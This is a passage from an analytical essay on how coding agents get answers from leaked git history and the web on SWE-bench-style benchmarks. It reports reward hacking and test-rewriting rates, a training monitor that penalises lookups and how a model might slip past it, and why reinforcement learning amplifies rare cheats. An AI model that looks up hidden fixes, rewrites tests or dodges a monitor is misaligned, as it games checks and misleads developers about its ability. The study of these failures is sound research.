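The count covers only CodeWorld. Zhang and colleagues report that models retrieved fixes from git history in both training and evaluation, and give an example but no rate. In a Django task, the model ran `git show` on the commit with the fix, changed the function accordingly and checked the result. The team later removed the revealing git history, the build directories, the installed copies of the target projects and the duplicate source folders. It also isolated the test files and restored them before grading. The paper gives no copying rate for the runs after these changes.

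The Qwen team returned to the subject in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, and this time gave figures. An automated review sorted the behaviour of the model Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks into seven categories, including "repository-history mining". History mining occurred in 21.11% of attempts, even though the team had already removed commits made after each pull request and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it.

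In these cleaned sandboxes, attempts that mined the history passed the tests 56.55% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. That implies a pass rate of about 60.9% for attempts without history mining, so those with it passed about 0.93 times as often. In CodeWorld, where the answers were still there, the equivalent ratio was 5.3. The models, tasks and kinds of lookup were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are roughly what one would expect if looking helps only when there is something to find. The slightly lower pass rate doesn't show that reading history does harm, because an agent may turn to the log when it is already stuck.

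The 21.11% figure also overestimates attempted cheating. The category includes `git log`, which developers use for ordinary reasons, and `git grep`, which by default searches the current files rather than the history. It also includes clearer cases, such as a task from WinForms, Microsoft's library for Windows desktop programs, in which the agent searched the log for the number of a pull request connected to the fix. The paper presents this as a risky search but doesn't show that it found anything.

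Two rarer behaviours were associated with success. In 4.32% of attempts the agent retrieved an explicit solution, such as the patch from the original pull request, and 72.34% of those attempts passed. In 7.03% it looked outside the sandbox for information about the fix, and 61.69% of those passed. Cleaning the git history had removed the advantage of local lookups, but not the advantage of finding answers elsewhere.

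The evidence for each training run takes a different form, so nobody should rank the models by it:

| Model | Reported in | Future commits in the images? | Evidence on lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Yes | Chart of suspicious phrases |
| Laguna M.1 | Adams and colleagues | Yes, in the benchmark | Score jump and examples |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next specialist | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | No | Charts of scores and examples of commands |
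| SWE-Master | *SWE-Master* | Not stated | Examples and a score comparison |
| GLM-5.2 | The Decoder | Not stated | Examples |
| Qwen models with 27 billion parameters | Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in some | Count for copied code, examples for git |
| Qwen-Turbo | *The Verification Horizon* | No | Counts, and charts of scores |

### Training with a penalty for looking up

*The Verification Horizon* compares reinforcement learning with and without a "behaviour monitor". The monitor checks the record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests, git operations and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns. These patterns include searching for the original pull request, querying commit hashes and opening a patch on GitHub. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a separate reviewing agent reads a sample of attempts and looks for new tricks to add to the list.

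The team tested the resulting models on three benchmarks and counted how many attempts passed and how many the monitor flagged. The total pass rates below are the sums of the flagged and unflagged passes:

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Attempts flagged | Flagged passes | Unflagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 51.5% | 41.4% | 36.5% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 2.1% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
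| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 31.2% | 23.8% | 50.7% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 1.6% | 0.8% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 30.6% | 20.6% | 33.4% | 54.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes | 0.2% | 0.1% | 50.3% | 50.4% |

The model trained without the monitor would lead on every benchmark on an ordinary leaderboard, which counts all passes. Its lead on SWE-bench Verified would be 12 percentage points, but more than half of its passes there involved behaviour that the monitor flagged. The training charts show that the ordinary pass rate stayed high while the rate of unflagged passes fell sharply late in the run, so a team that watched only the reward would have missed the problem.

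Unflagged passes on SWE-bench Verified rose from 36.5% to 65.0%, but some of that 28.5-point rise may not reflect a gain in skill, because the measure counts every flagged pass as a failure, even when the agent could have fixed the bug without help. For the model trained without the monitor, 48.5% of attempts were unflagged, and about three quarters of those passed. Those may have been the easier tasks, so this pass rate doesn't show that it was the better programmer, but it gives no sign that the model had forgotten how to fix bugs. Running both models in sandboxes without the answers would be a fairer test of skill.

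The fall in flagged attempts also needs careful interpretation, because the same monitor was used to shape the training and to measure the result. If the model had learned a way to look up answers that wasn't on the list, its attempts would have counted as clean. The reviewing agent makes this less likely because it keeps searching for new tricks, but it works from samples and can miss a trick that is rare or well disguised. The flags cover web searches and other shortcuts as well as git lookups, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from git history.

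## Why reinforcement learning finds a leak before evaluation does

The idea that reinforcement learning finds a leak first combines two claims. The first is that training turns a model that rarely looks up the fix into one that often does. Arithmetic, small experiments and real training runs all support this claim. The second is that developers notice the leak during training, before an evaluation alerts them. This claim is weaker, because Kahn found the SWE-bench leak in evaluation transcripts and Poolside found its own leak through a suspicious benchmark score.

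### How many chances a rare lookup gets

Suppose a model looks up the answer in one rollout in 1,000. An evaluation on SWE-bench Verified takes 500 rollouts, so the expected number of lookups is 0.5, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 39%. The lookup rate is illustrative, as are the numbers in the worked examples below.

A training run makes far more attempts than an evaluation. If each step uses 64 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, the model makes 1,024 attempts per step and 204,800 over 200 steps. If one attempt in 1,000 includes a lookup of the hidden tests or reference fix, the run will include about 205 lookups, even if training doesn't make them more frequent. The chance of at least one lookup is 64% in the first step and over 99% by the end of the fifth.

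A popular benchmark also accumulates attempts. A hundred submissions to SWE-bench Verified produce 50,000 rollouts, which would contain about 50 lookups at this rate. But the rollouts are spread across many models and teams, and a team that checks only its own submission has 500.

The calculation also assumes that lookups are equally likely on every task. In practice they are more common on hard ones, so the real number depends on which tasks the developers choose.

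### What one successful lookup does to the model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning, compares each rollout with the others on the same task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, write the comparison, called the advantage, as follows:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm doesn't identify which action earned the reward, so if a rollout passes after running `git log --all`, training reinforces that command along with the other actions.

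Suppose one rollout in 16 passes on a hard task, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +3.87. On an easier task where 14 of the 16 rollouts pass, each success gets only +0.38. If the single pass on the hard task came from looking up the answer, training reinforces that rollout about ten times as strongly as an ordinary success on the easier task.

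| Passes in 16 rollouts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Sum over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 16 | 0 | None | 0 |

The row with no passes matters most. If the model can't solve a task, all 16 rollouts fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. If one rollout then passes by looking up the fix, the only thing the model can learn from that task is to do the same.

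Part of the imbalance comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, and finds that the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest tasks. Without the division, the lone pass would get 0.94 and each of the 14 passes 0.13. The lone pass would still get about 7.5 times as much, so dropping the division wouldn't remove the problem.

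Hard tasks don't necessarily dominate training, even when one rollout gets a big push. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives the total weight that GRPO-style training gives each question, which shrinks towards zero for questions the model almost never gets right. The two results are compatible because the big push is rare. At one lookup per 1,000 rollouts, only about one in 63 groups of 16 rollouts contains a lookup. If the model can't otherwise solve the task, the other 62 groups contribute nothing.

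### Why the habit grows slowly and then quickly

A small model of the process shows what follows from this. Let q be the probability that the agent looks up the answer, a its pass rate when it does, and b its pass rate when it tries to solve the task. Its expected reward is then qa + (1 − q)b. Training doesn't change q directly. It changes the network's parameters, and the closest simple stand-in for these is the logit of q, log(q / (1 − q)), which can take any value while q stays between 0 and 1. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to this logit is:

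gradient = q(1 − q) × (a − b)

The factor q is there because training can only reward lookups that happen. The factor 1 − q is there because the algorithm also needs rollouts without a lookup to compare them with. The last factor is the advantage of looking up over solving. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, again as an illustration, the gradient changes like this:

| Lookup probability | Gradient |
|---|---|
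| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.045 |

The push toward lookups is 250 times as strong when the lookup rate is 50% as when it is 0.1%. If the logit moves in proportion to the gradient, the rise from 0.1% to 1% takes 89% of the time needed to reach 50%. The rise from 1% to 10% takes another 9%, and the rise from 10% to 50% takes about 1%. A developer who checks for lookups during most of that time would find very few and might reasonably conclude there was no problem.

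Real training is probably less lopsided, because many optimisers enlarge small gradients. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives a rough check. The company, which makes tools for training models, asked a model with about a billion parameters to write a story about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It ran a separate experiment for each word:

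| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The rarer words took longer, and in the company's related experiments the rate stayed near zero before climbing to about half within roughly 20 steps. But the slow phase was shorter than the simple model predicts. "Midnight" started out about five times as common as "copper", so under that model it should have reached half four to five times as fast, but it was only 2.5 times as fast.

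Prime Intellect's experiment shows that a behaviour too rare to appear in most small samples can become common within about a hundred training steps. The table isn't enough to support Prime Intellect's broader conclusion that no hack is too rare for training to amplify. All the starting rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in just one of 640 sampled stories, so its true rate is very uncertain. Adding a word is also much easier than finding a commit, reading it and applying the right part.

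Deng and colleagues studied the timing on a larger scale, with 325 training runs on programming puzzles. In one setting, the models could cheat by writing their own test function, and in another, by hard-coding answers to the example tests. The team recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. That step could come earlier with more rollouts per puzzle, which fits the counting argument.

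Their other results show effects that the simple model leaves out. A model that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach half, so q alone doesn't determine the timing. Cheating on one puzzle could also make the model more likely to cheat on others, so a leak in a few sandboxes may affect behaviour in clean ones. Training on easy puzzles first tended to bring widespread cheating sooner, perhaps because the hard puzzles then came together at the end, when honest successes were too rare to compete with cheating.

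Chance also has a large effect on the timing. Predictions of the typical timing in five runs, based on five other runs of the same training recipe, were off by about 24% on average. A developer who trains once in a leaking sandbox and sees no lookups may have stopped too early.

### Why an evaluation can miss the same leak

The model's weights are fixed during an evaluation, so the 500th rollout is no more likely to contain a lookup than the first. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a lookup, lookups raise the expected score by at most 0.1 percentage points, or half a task out of 500.

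The pass rate would not reveal lookups even if they were common, because the tests check only the finished code. The training reward does not reveal them either, as the Qwen team's run without a monitor showed.

Training can make a leak much easier to find, though it doesn't reveal the leak by itself. If an agent uses the leak in one rollout in 1,000, someone who reads ten transcripts has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. Once training has raised the rate to one in two, ten transcripts will almost certainly include an example. This holds whether the transcripts come from the training run or from an evaluation of the trained model.

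Zhang and colleagues found models looking up answers in both training and evaluation. In an evaluation on FeatureBench, a benchmark for building software features, a model recovered the code it was supposed to write from a parallel source directory and then fixed the import errors. The researchers caught this because they had the trajectories as well as the scores.

A deliberate search can also find a leak before training reveals it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a later Xiaomi model, describes "adversarial screening" of training environments as well as audits during training. The screening uncovered many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that its clean-up procedures didn't cover. So training amplifies leaks that the model has already found, but it is a poor substitute for a deliberate search.

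### Could the models simply have become more capable?

To recover a fix from git history, an agent has to know that git keeps other commits, find the right one and adapt its changes to the current code. The need for these skills might explain why the confirmed SWE-bench cases begin with the models of 2025, even if reinforcement learning played no special role.

But greater capability should also reduce the incentive to look up answers. In the simple model, this incentive depends on a − b, the gap between copying and solving. As an agent gets better at fixing bugs, b rises and the gap shrinks. More capable agents can still look up answers more often if the tasks also get harder, or if their ability to find answers improves faster than their ability to write them.

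Measurements across models don't show a simple link between success and exploit use either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50 MB log, but a nearby directory held a file with the precomputed answers. OpenAI's o3 copied them in two tool calls, while searching the log takes about eight. Across the standard tasks, o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time and used an exploit in 11.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time and used no exploits.

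Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, used them in 13.9%. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%.

This is the most direct comparison of its kind, but Thaman acknowledges that the models differ in their whole post-training process, not only in reinforcement learning. The reported rates are also hard to reconcile with the sample size. Each task family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of the steps, yet the rates given for DeepSeek-V3 in the four families range from 0.4% to 0.8%. The gap between the models is large enough that its direction is probably right, but the exact figures are less reliable.

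The Claude result is also evidence against the simpler claim that reinforcement learning makes every model cheat. Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of those models' training, alongside work on safety and helpfulness. Even so, the two Claude models with exploit rates of zero, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, had rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions of the tasks. Each increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but the exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

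*The Verification Horizon* provides better evidence that the reward matters. The Qwen team compared two models that had both been through reinforcement learning for the same kind of work, and penalising one for suspicious behaviour nearly eliminated its flagged attempts. A general rise in capability can't easily explain that difference.

### Could unclear instructions be to blame?

An agent told only to fix a bug may not know that it isn't supposed to read later commits. Claude's openness in the pytest case fits this explanation. So does Thaman's finding that, where a model's reasoning was visible, 72% of exploit cases included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. A clearer prompt might well prevent some lookups.

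Instructions can't explain why lookups increase during a single training run, because they stay the same from the first step to the last. They also can't easily explain differences between models that receive the same instructions. Gui gave nine models the same harness, tools and system prompt, and the models differed widely in how often they searched for the fix.

Gui concludes that the habit is a "learned shortcut" from training environments that leaked. That is plausible, but his experiment can't establish it because he compared finished models, not how their developers trained them. A model could also have learned the trick from Kahn's report and the discussion that followed, which have been on the web since September 2025.

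Instructions may also backfire during training. In one Prime Intellect experiment, training secretly rewarded the small model for using the word "silver". When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, its use of the word rose sharply from step 41, compared with step 64 without that instruction. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not". Each condition was run only once, so the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to test a prohibition before relying on it.

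### Habits copied from another model

Developers often train a model on examples written by a stronger one before they begin reinforcement learning. If some of those examples contain cheating, the model may start with a habit it would not have found on its own.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target. The problem is in one file and the test is in another, and the model can change both. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly when a model has cheated.

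The experiment began with eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the game. The next step was to collect about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and keep the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were cheats. After training on all 15,599 solutions, the models that had not learned to cheat still almost never did, but further reinforcement learning made cheating common in some of them. The cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during this training. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

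In the control experiment, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. For Qwen2.5-7B, then, the examples with cheats barely changed behaviour at first, but they gave reinforcement learning something to amplify. In terms of the simple model, they raised q from practically zero to a level at which training could find the cheat.

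The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target.

In another experiment, the team kept the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Larger shares generally led to earlier cheating. Llama 3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three cases, even though the 5% set contained only 100 cheats. Its rate had stayed below 20% with the original examples, which contained nearly twice as many cheats among far more honest solutions. The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number, although the two experiments also differed in how much training the model received.

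This route is a risk for coding agents because developers often keep only the attempts that pass the tests as training examples. If attempts that copy the fix pass more often than attempts that don't, this filter increases the share of copied fixes in the examples. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, warns of this contamination. The model's developers check trajectories with rules and a language-model judge, and exclude confirmed cases from training.

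Copied examples can replace reinforcement learning only as an explanation of how the habit starts. Two of the eight Countdown-Code models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B did so only after training on the contaminated examples. The result may not carry over to git lookups, because cheating in the game takes a single response and involves editing a file in plain view, whereas a lookup can take several commands and leaves the tests unchanged.

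### When reinforcement learning doesn't find the shortcut

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is evidence that training does not always find an exploit. The non-profit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of flaw in their graders, and put hints in the descriptions to help a model work out the flaw. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, hoping to see them learn to cheat.

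The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. The researchers tried one and several turns per problem, different mixtures of flaws and different training settings, but got high rates of cheating only when they told the models to look for exploits. In one run, their measure of cheating rose about five times more slowly than the ordinary reward. The measure also overstated cheating, because it counted some honest but buggy solutions that weak tests had passed.

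EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. Since the two models were about equally able to find exploits, this difference is further evidence that capability alone doesn't explain cheating.

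The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. That can't be the whole explanation, since Deng and colleagues' Qwen 3 models learned to cheat. The type of loophole probably matters too. Some of EleutherAI's loopholes were hard to deduce, so the models may have started with a q too close to zero for an affordable training run to amplify. A future commit is much easier to find, because an ordinary command like `git log --all` can reveal one by accident. This may explain the lookups that *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes, which Xiaomi saw when it trained Qwen3-32B in leaking images.

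### What a controlled comparison would need

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same prompt and harness, and change only whether the sandbox contains the fix and whether the starting examples contain lookups. They would then test every copy in the same set of leaking and clean sandboxes. The explanations predict different results:

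| Main cause of lookups | Fix in the sandbox, clean examples | Fix removed, clean examples | Fix removed, examples with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for successful lookups | Rise during training | Stay rare | Don't rise further |
| General capability | Rise | Rise about as much | Rise |
| Copied habits | Stay rare | Stay rare | Common from the start |
| Unclear instructions | Change mainly with the prompt | Change mainly with the prompt | Change mainly with the prompt |

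A fourth group, with both the fix in the sandbox and lookups in the examples, would show whether the two reinforce each other as they did in Countdown-Code. Each group would need several runs because timing varied so much between identical runs in SimHack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says researchers should also state how they decided what counted as an exploit and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. It also warns against inferring the effect of model size from differences between finished models.

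Choosing a starting model for experiments on reward hacking involves a trade-off. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes experiments that use Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2-3B because these models came out before reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became a standard part of training. A newer model might already have learned to cheat in its developer's sandboxes, and researchers could not then tell whether the cheating came from that earlier training or from the experiment. But models that small and old are unlikely to fix many real bugs in a large repository, so honest fixes might earn too little reward to compete with lookups. A developer could avoid this trade-off by starting from a version of one of its own recent models saved before any reinforcement learning.

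## How the same git leak returned in later benchmarks

When SWE-bench's maintainers repaired their images in September 2025, other groups were already building benchmarks the same way with their own code. One was SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. In the spring of 2026, agents could still read future commits in its containers and in those of at least two other benchmarks.

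Whether an agent can read the fix depends on the code that built the image, which copy of the image the evaluator has, and any cleaning done when the container starts. Repairing one often left the others unchanged.

### Two reports about SWE-Bench Pro

The leak in SWE-Bench Pro became public in 2025, as issue 7 on the benchmark's GitHub repository. It was still there, and had been reported again as issue 93, when Adams and colleagues investigated the sudden jump in Laguna's score. Issue 93 dates from no later than 11 May 2026, when Poolside published its findings, because GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence and Poolside's repair is number 94. By that date, the leak had been public for more than four months.

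*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that the benchmark's original setup ran `git reset --hard` to return to the base commit but removed none of the history. SWE-bench, whose leak had just made news, had at least removed the remote, so SWE-Bench Pro started with less protection.

CAIS ran its tests in Harbor, a framework for running agents on many benchmarks. Harbor uses adapters, code that converts each benchmark's tasks to a common format, and every adapter can produce another set of images. CAIS submitted repairs to Harbor as pull requests 1070 and 1077 and published its own cleaned copy of SWE-Bench Pro, but warned that the official copy in Harbor's registry might still be unpatched. Poolside later submitted another repair for the SWE-Bench Pro adapter as pull request 1593. For a while, two teams could both report a score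 on "SWE-Bench Pro in Harbor" when only one of them had closed the leak.

### The same fault in other benchmarks

Poolside also checked three benchmarks that apply the SWE-bench method to several programming languages. It found some form of the fault in each, and submitted four repairs in all:

| Benchmark | What Poolside found | Repairs Poolside submitted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Unpruned history in the images | Pull request 94 to the benchmark, 1593 to Harbor |
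| Multi-SWE-bench | The same fault | Pull request 101 to the benchmark, 1596 to Harbor |
| SWE-PolyBench | Unpruned history if someone runs the build code, but clean published images | None listed |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Other branches removed, but tags that may lead to the fix | None listed |

SWE-PolyBench's builders must have cleaned the images they published without adding that step to the code they released. The published images are safe to download, but anyone who rebuilds them, perhaps to add tasks or produce training environments, gets the leak back. SWE-bench had the opposite problem after September 2025, because its code had been fixed but old images were still in circulation. An auditor who reads only the build code would therefore wrongly conclude that SWE-PolyBench's published images leak and that an old SWE-bench image doesn't. The reliable check is to start the container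 that the agent will use and look for future commits there.

Private benchmarks can have the same leak. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own merged pull requests. Agents recovered some of the solutions through git history. Using a private codebase helps against memorisation, but it doesn't stop agents from finding solutions this way.

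### Old images in local stores

An evaluator who has downloaded a benchmark's images has little reason to download them again. The images for SWE-Bench Pro take up 2.3 TB, according to CAIS, and container software normally reuses a local copy with the right name. An old image also still contains the bug to be fixed, its tests still run, and no error message appears when an agent reads a future commit.

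The leak returned at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had searched git history for the fix and extracted it in 9% of 731 attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 66. He explains in a footnote that Cursor's stored images were older than SWE-bench's repair. That can't fully explain these 66 attempts, because Scale AI builds SWE-Bench Pro's images from separate code that the repair didn't change. The explanation fits SWE-bench Multilingual better, which Cursor also ran, because that benchmark belongs to the SWE-bench project.

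Old images also inflated a score for IQuest-Coder-V1, IQuestLab's family of coding models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. IQuestLab first announced 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to aicybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, it had used outdated images in which the model could read future commits. IQuestLab then repeated the test in the official environment and got 76.2%, the score now listed on its download page, *IQuest-Coder-V1 Model Family*.

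The difference of 5.2 percentage points, or 26 of 500 tasks, changed the model's rank among its competitors. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several commercial models, the highest-scoring of which is Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. The original score of 81.4% would have put IQuest's model first. At 76.2%, it ties with Gemini 3 Pro, just behind GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

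IQuestLab published the trajectories along with the score, and outsiders found the lookups in them. A developer who wanted to hide copying would be very unlikely to publish the trajectories, so an oversight seems much more likely. Still, IQuestLab might well have caught the lookups before the announcement if someone there had read a few dozen trajectories.

The corrected score removes the effect of readable future commits but not any effect of memorisation. IQuest's training data included patches from repository histories, each with the state of the project before and after the change. The developers say they removed overlaps with common benchmarks, which should help, but rerunning the test in clean images can't confirm that.

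### Cleaning that covered only Python

The repair for the git leak worked in part of SWE-bench Multilingual but missed most of the benchmark. The image-building code that *Claw-SWE-Bench* used cleaned only the Python repositories. In the others, it removed only the remote, which fits Poolside's finding that the branches were gone but the tags remained. An agent could take a pull request's number from the task description and search the history for the commit that fixed the bug.

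A developer could easily miss this mistake, because SWE-bench Verified, the best-known set of tasks, contains only Python projects, and the repair would have worked when tested there. The mistake was still present at least seven months after SWE-bench's first repair, since one of the eight models in the before-and-after comparison that ran with the leak was Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April 2026.

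The comparison is useful because the researchers kept the same 300 Multilingual tasks and the same harness, OpenClaw, and blocked the internet except for the connection to the model, so the web can't account for the difference. Cursor blocked the git history and the web at the same time, so the drop in its scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

No model's score rose. Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 percentage points. Kimi 2.6's fell by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

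A fall of 8 points can easily change a ranking. In the cleaned results for the full benchmark, which adds 50 Python tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 273 of 350 and Opus 4.7 solved 270. If Opus had solved 24 more (8% of the other 300 tasks), it would have led by 21 tasks instead of trailing by three, unless the leak had also helped GPT-5.5.

### How much of a small fall could be chance

Each of these before-and-after scores comes from a single run. A model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so two runs would differ somewhat even if nobody had touched the images. If p is the model's chance of passing a given task, and the runs are independent, the usual size of that difference, in tasks, is:

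standard deviation = √(2 × sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks)

Only tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails add to the sum, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* doesn't say how many there are. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of passing each of 60 of the 300 tasks, and its result on the rest never changes. The standard deviation is then about 5.5 tasks, or 1.8 percentage points. For a model that passes 75% of tasks overall, the standard deviation is largest if it has a 75% chance of passing every task, which gives 10.6 tasks, or 3.5 points.

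The table shows each drop divided by the standard deviation under these two assumptions. It includes IQuest's correction, scaled up to 500 tasks. Chance alone often produces a result near 1 but very rarely one above 3.

| Model | Fall in tasks | If a fifth of tasks are toss-ups | If every task has a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 of 300 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 15 of 300 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
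| Qwen 3.6-flash | 6 of 300 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 26 of 500 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Chance could easily explain Qwen's fall and, in the worst case, Kimi's too. Opus's fall is hard to explain by chance, although some allowance is needed because it was the largest among eight models. In the worst case, chance alone would make a single model fall that far about 1% of the time, and at least one of eight about 9% of the time.

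The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because real tasks differ a lot in difficulty and the few repeated runs in *Claw-SWE-Bench* agree closely. With OpenClaw, GLM 5.1 solved an average of 249.3 of the 350 tasks over three runs and 252 in a run listed separately, while both figures for Qwen 3.6-flash were 213. This agreement is weak evidence, since it covers only two models and the separate run may be one of the three.

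The pattern across models is stronger evidence than most of the individual falls. If cleaning made no difference, each model's score would be about as likely to go up as down, and the chance that none of the eight would go up is less than 1%, even allowing for ties. That calculation treats the models as independent, but something else that changed between the two rounds, such as the harness, could have lowered all the scores together. The simplest check would be to count how often the models looked up the fix in the earlier runs, but *Claw-SWE-Bench* doesn't report this. If Opus had opened the fix in most of the tasks that it later failed, that would largely settle whether cleaning caused its fall.

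### How often Claude looked up the fix

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit that counted how often agents looked up the answer. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each attempt had really solved the problem, and marked it "CHEATED" if the agent had passed by reading the answer, for example by running `git log --all` or `git show` on the commit with the fix.

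Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each received this verdict in more than 12% of attempts. These attempts made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models received it in around 1% of attempts, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The percentages come from small samples. Datacurve reviewed about 90 attempts per model, and 12% of 90 is about 11. If 11 attempts were 18% of Opus 4.7's passes, it passed about 61 times, and the same calculation gives about 44 passes for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's share is higher, at 25%, because it had fewer other passes, not because it looked up more answers. Each model tried every task three times, so the 11 attempts could come from as few as four tasks, and a different sample of 30 tasks might have given a very different figure.

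Finding no lookups in 90 attempts by the GPT models only rules out a rate above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and only if the judge missed none. The zero also suggests that the judge didn't often flag honest work, because it would probably have flagged some of the GPT models' passes too. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with a rival benchmark, but the difference between Claude and GPT is large enough to take seriously. Datacurve also published its trajectories, so others can check the verdicts.

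The 18% and 25% don't measure how much the leak raised Claude's scores, because an agent may look up a fix it could have written itself. Jain found that Opus 4.6 scored less than one percentage point lower on SWE-Bench Pro after Cursor closed off the history and most of the web. If Opus 4.6 had needed every lookup that Datacurve counted, its score should have fallen by about 12 points. CAIS's result shows no sign of a large fall either. It got 56.7% for the same model with its own setup, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported, although the two used different harnesses.

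Perhaps Opus 4.6 could solve most of those tasks without help. It may also have looked up fewer answers at Cursor, since the number of attempts depends on the prompt, according to Jain. For example, he saw more attempts when he told the model to keep working without stopping.

On SWE-Bench Pro, copying can also help an agent that already knows how to fix the bug. Datacurve judged that the benchmark's tests often reject correct work, and VentureBeat gives the rate as 24%. In one case, the developers reorganised a private helper function, and the tests imported it by name. An agent that solved the problem correctly without that function failed, but it would have known to include the function if it had read the reference fix.

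## Answers found outside git: packages, container files and the web

In Jain's audit at Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the fix from git history in 9% of its attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and found it on the public web in 57%. Cleaning the repository only stops the agent from finding the fix in git history. After developers merge a fix, it ships in the software's next release, which package registries and Linux distributions then copy. The merged change also stays on the project's public page, and the benchmark's dataset includes it alongside the hidden tests.

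### Later releases in package registries

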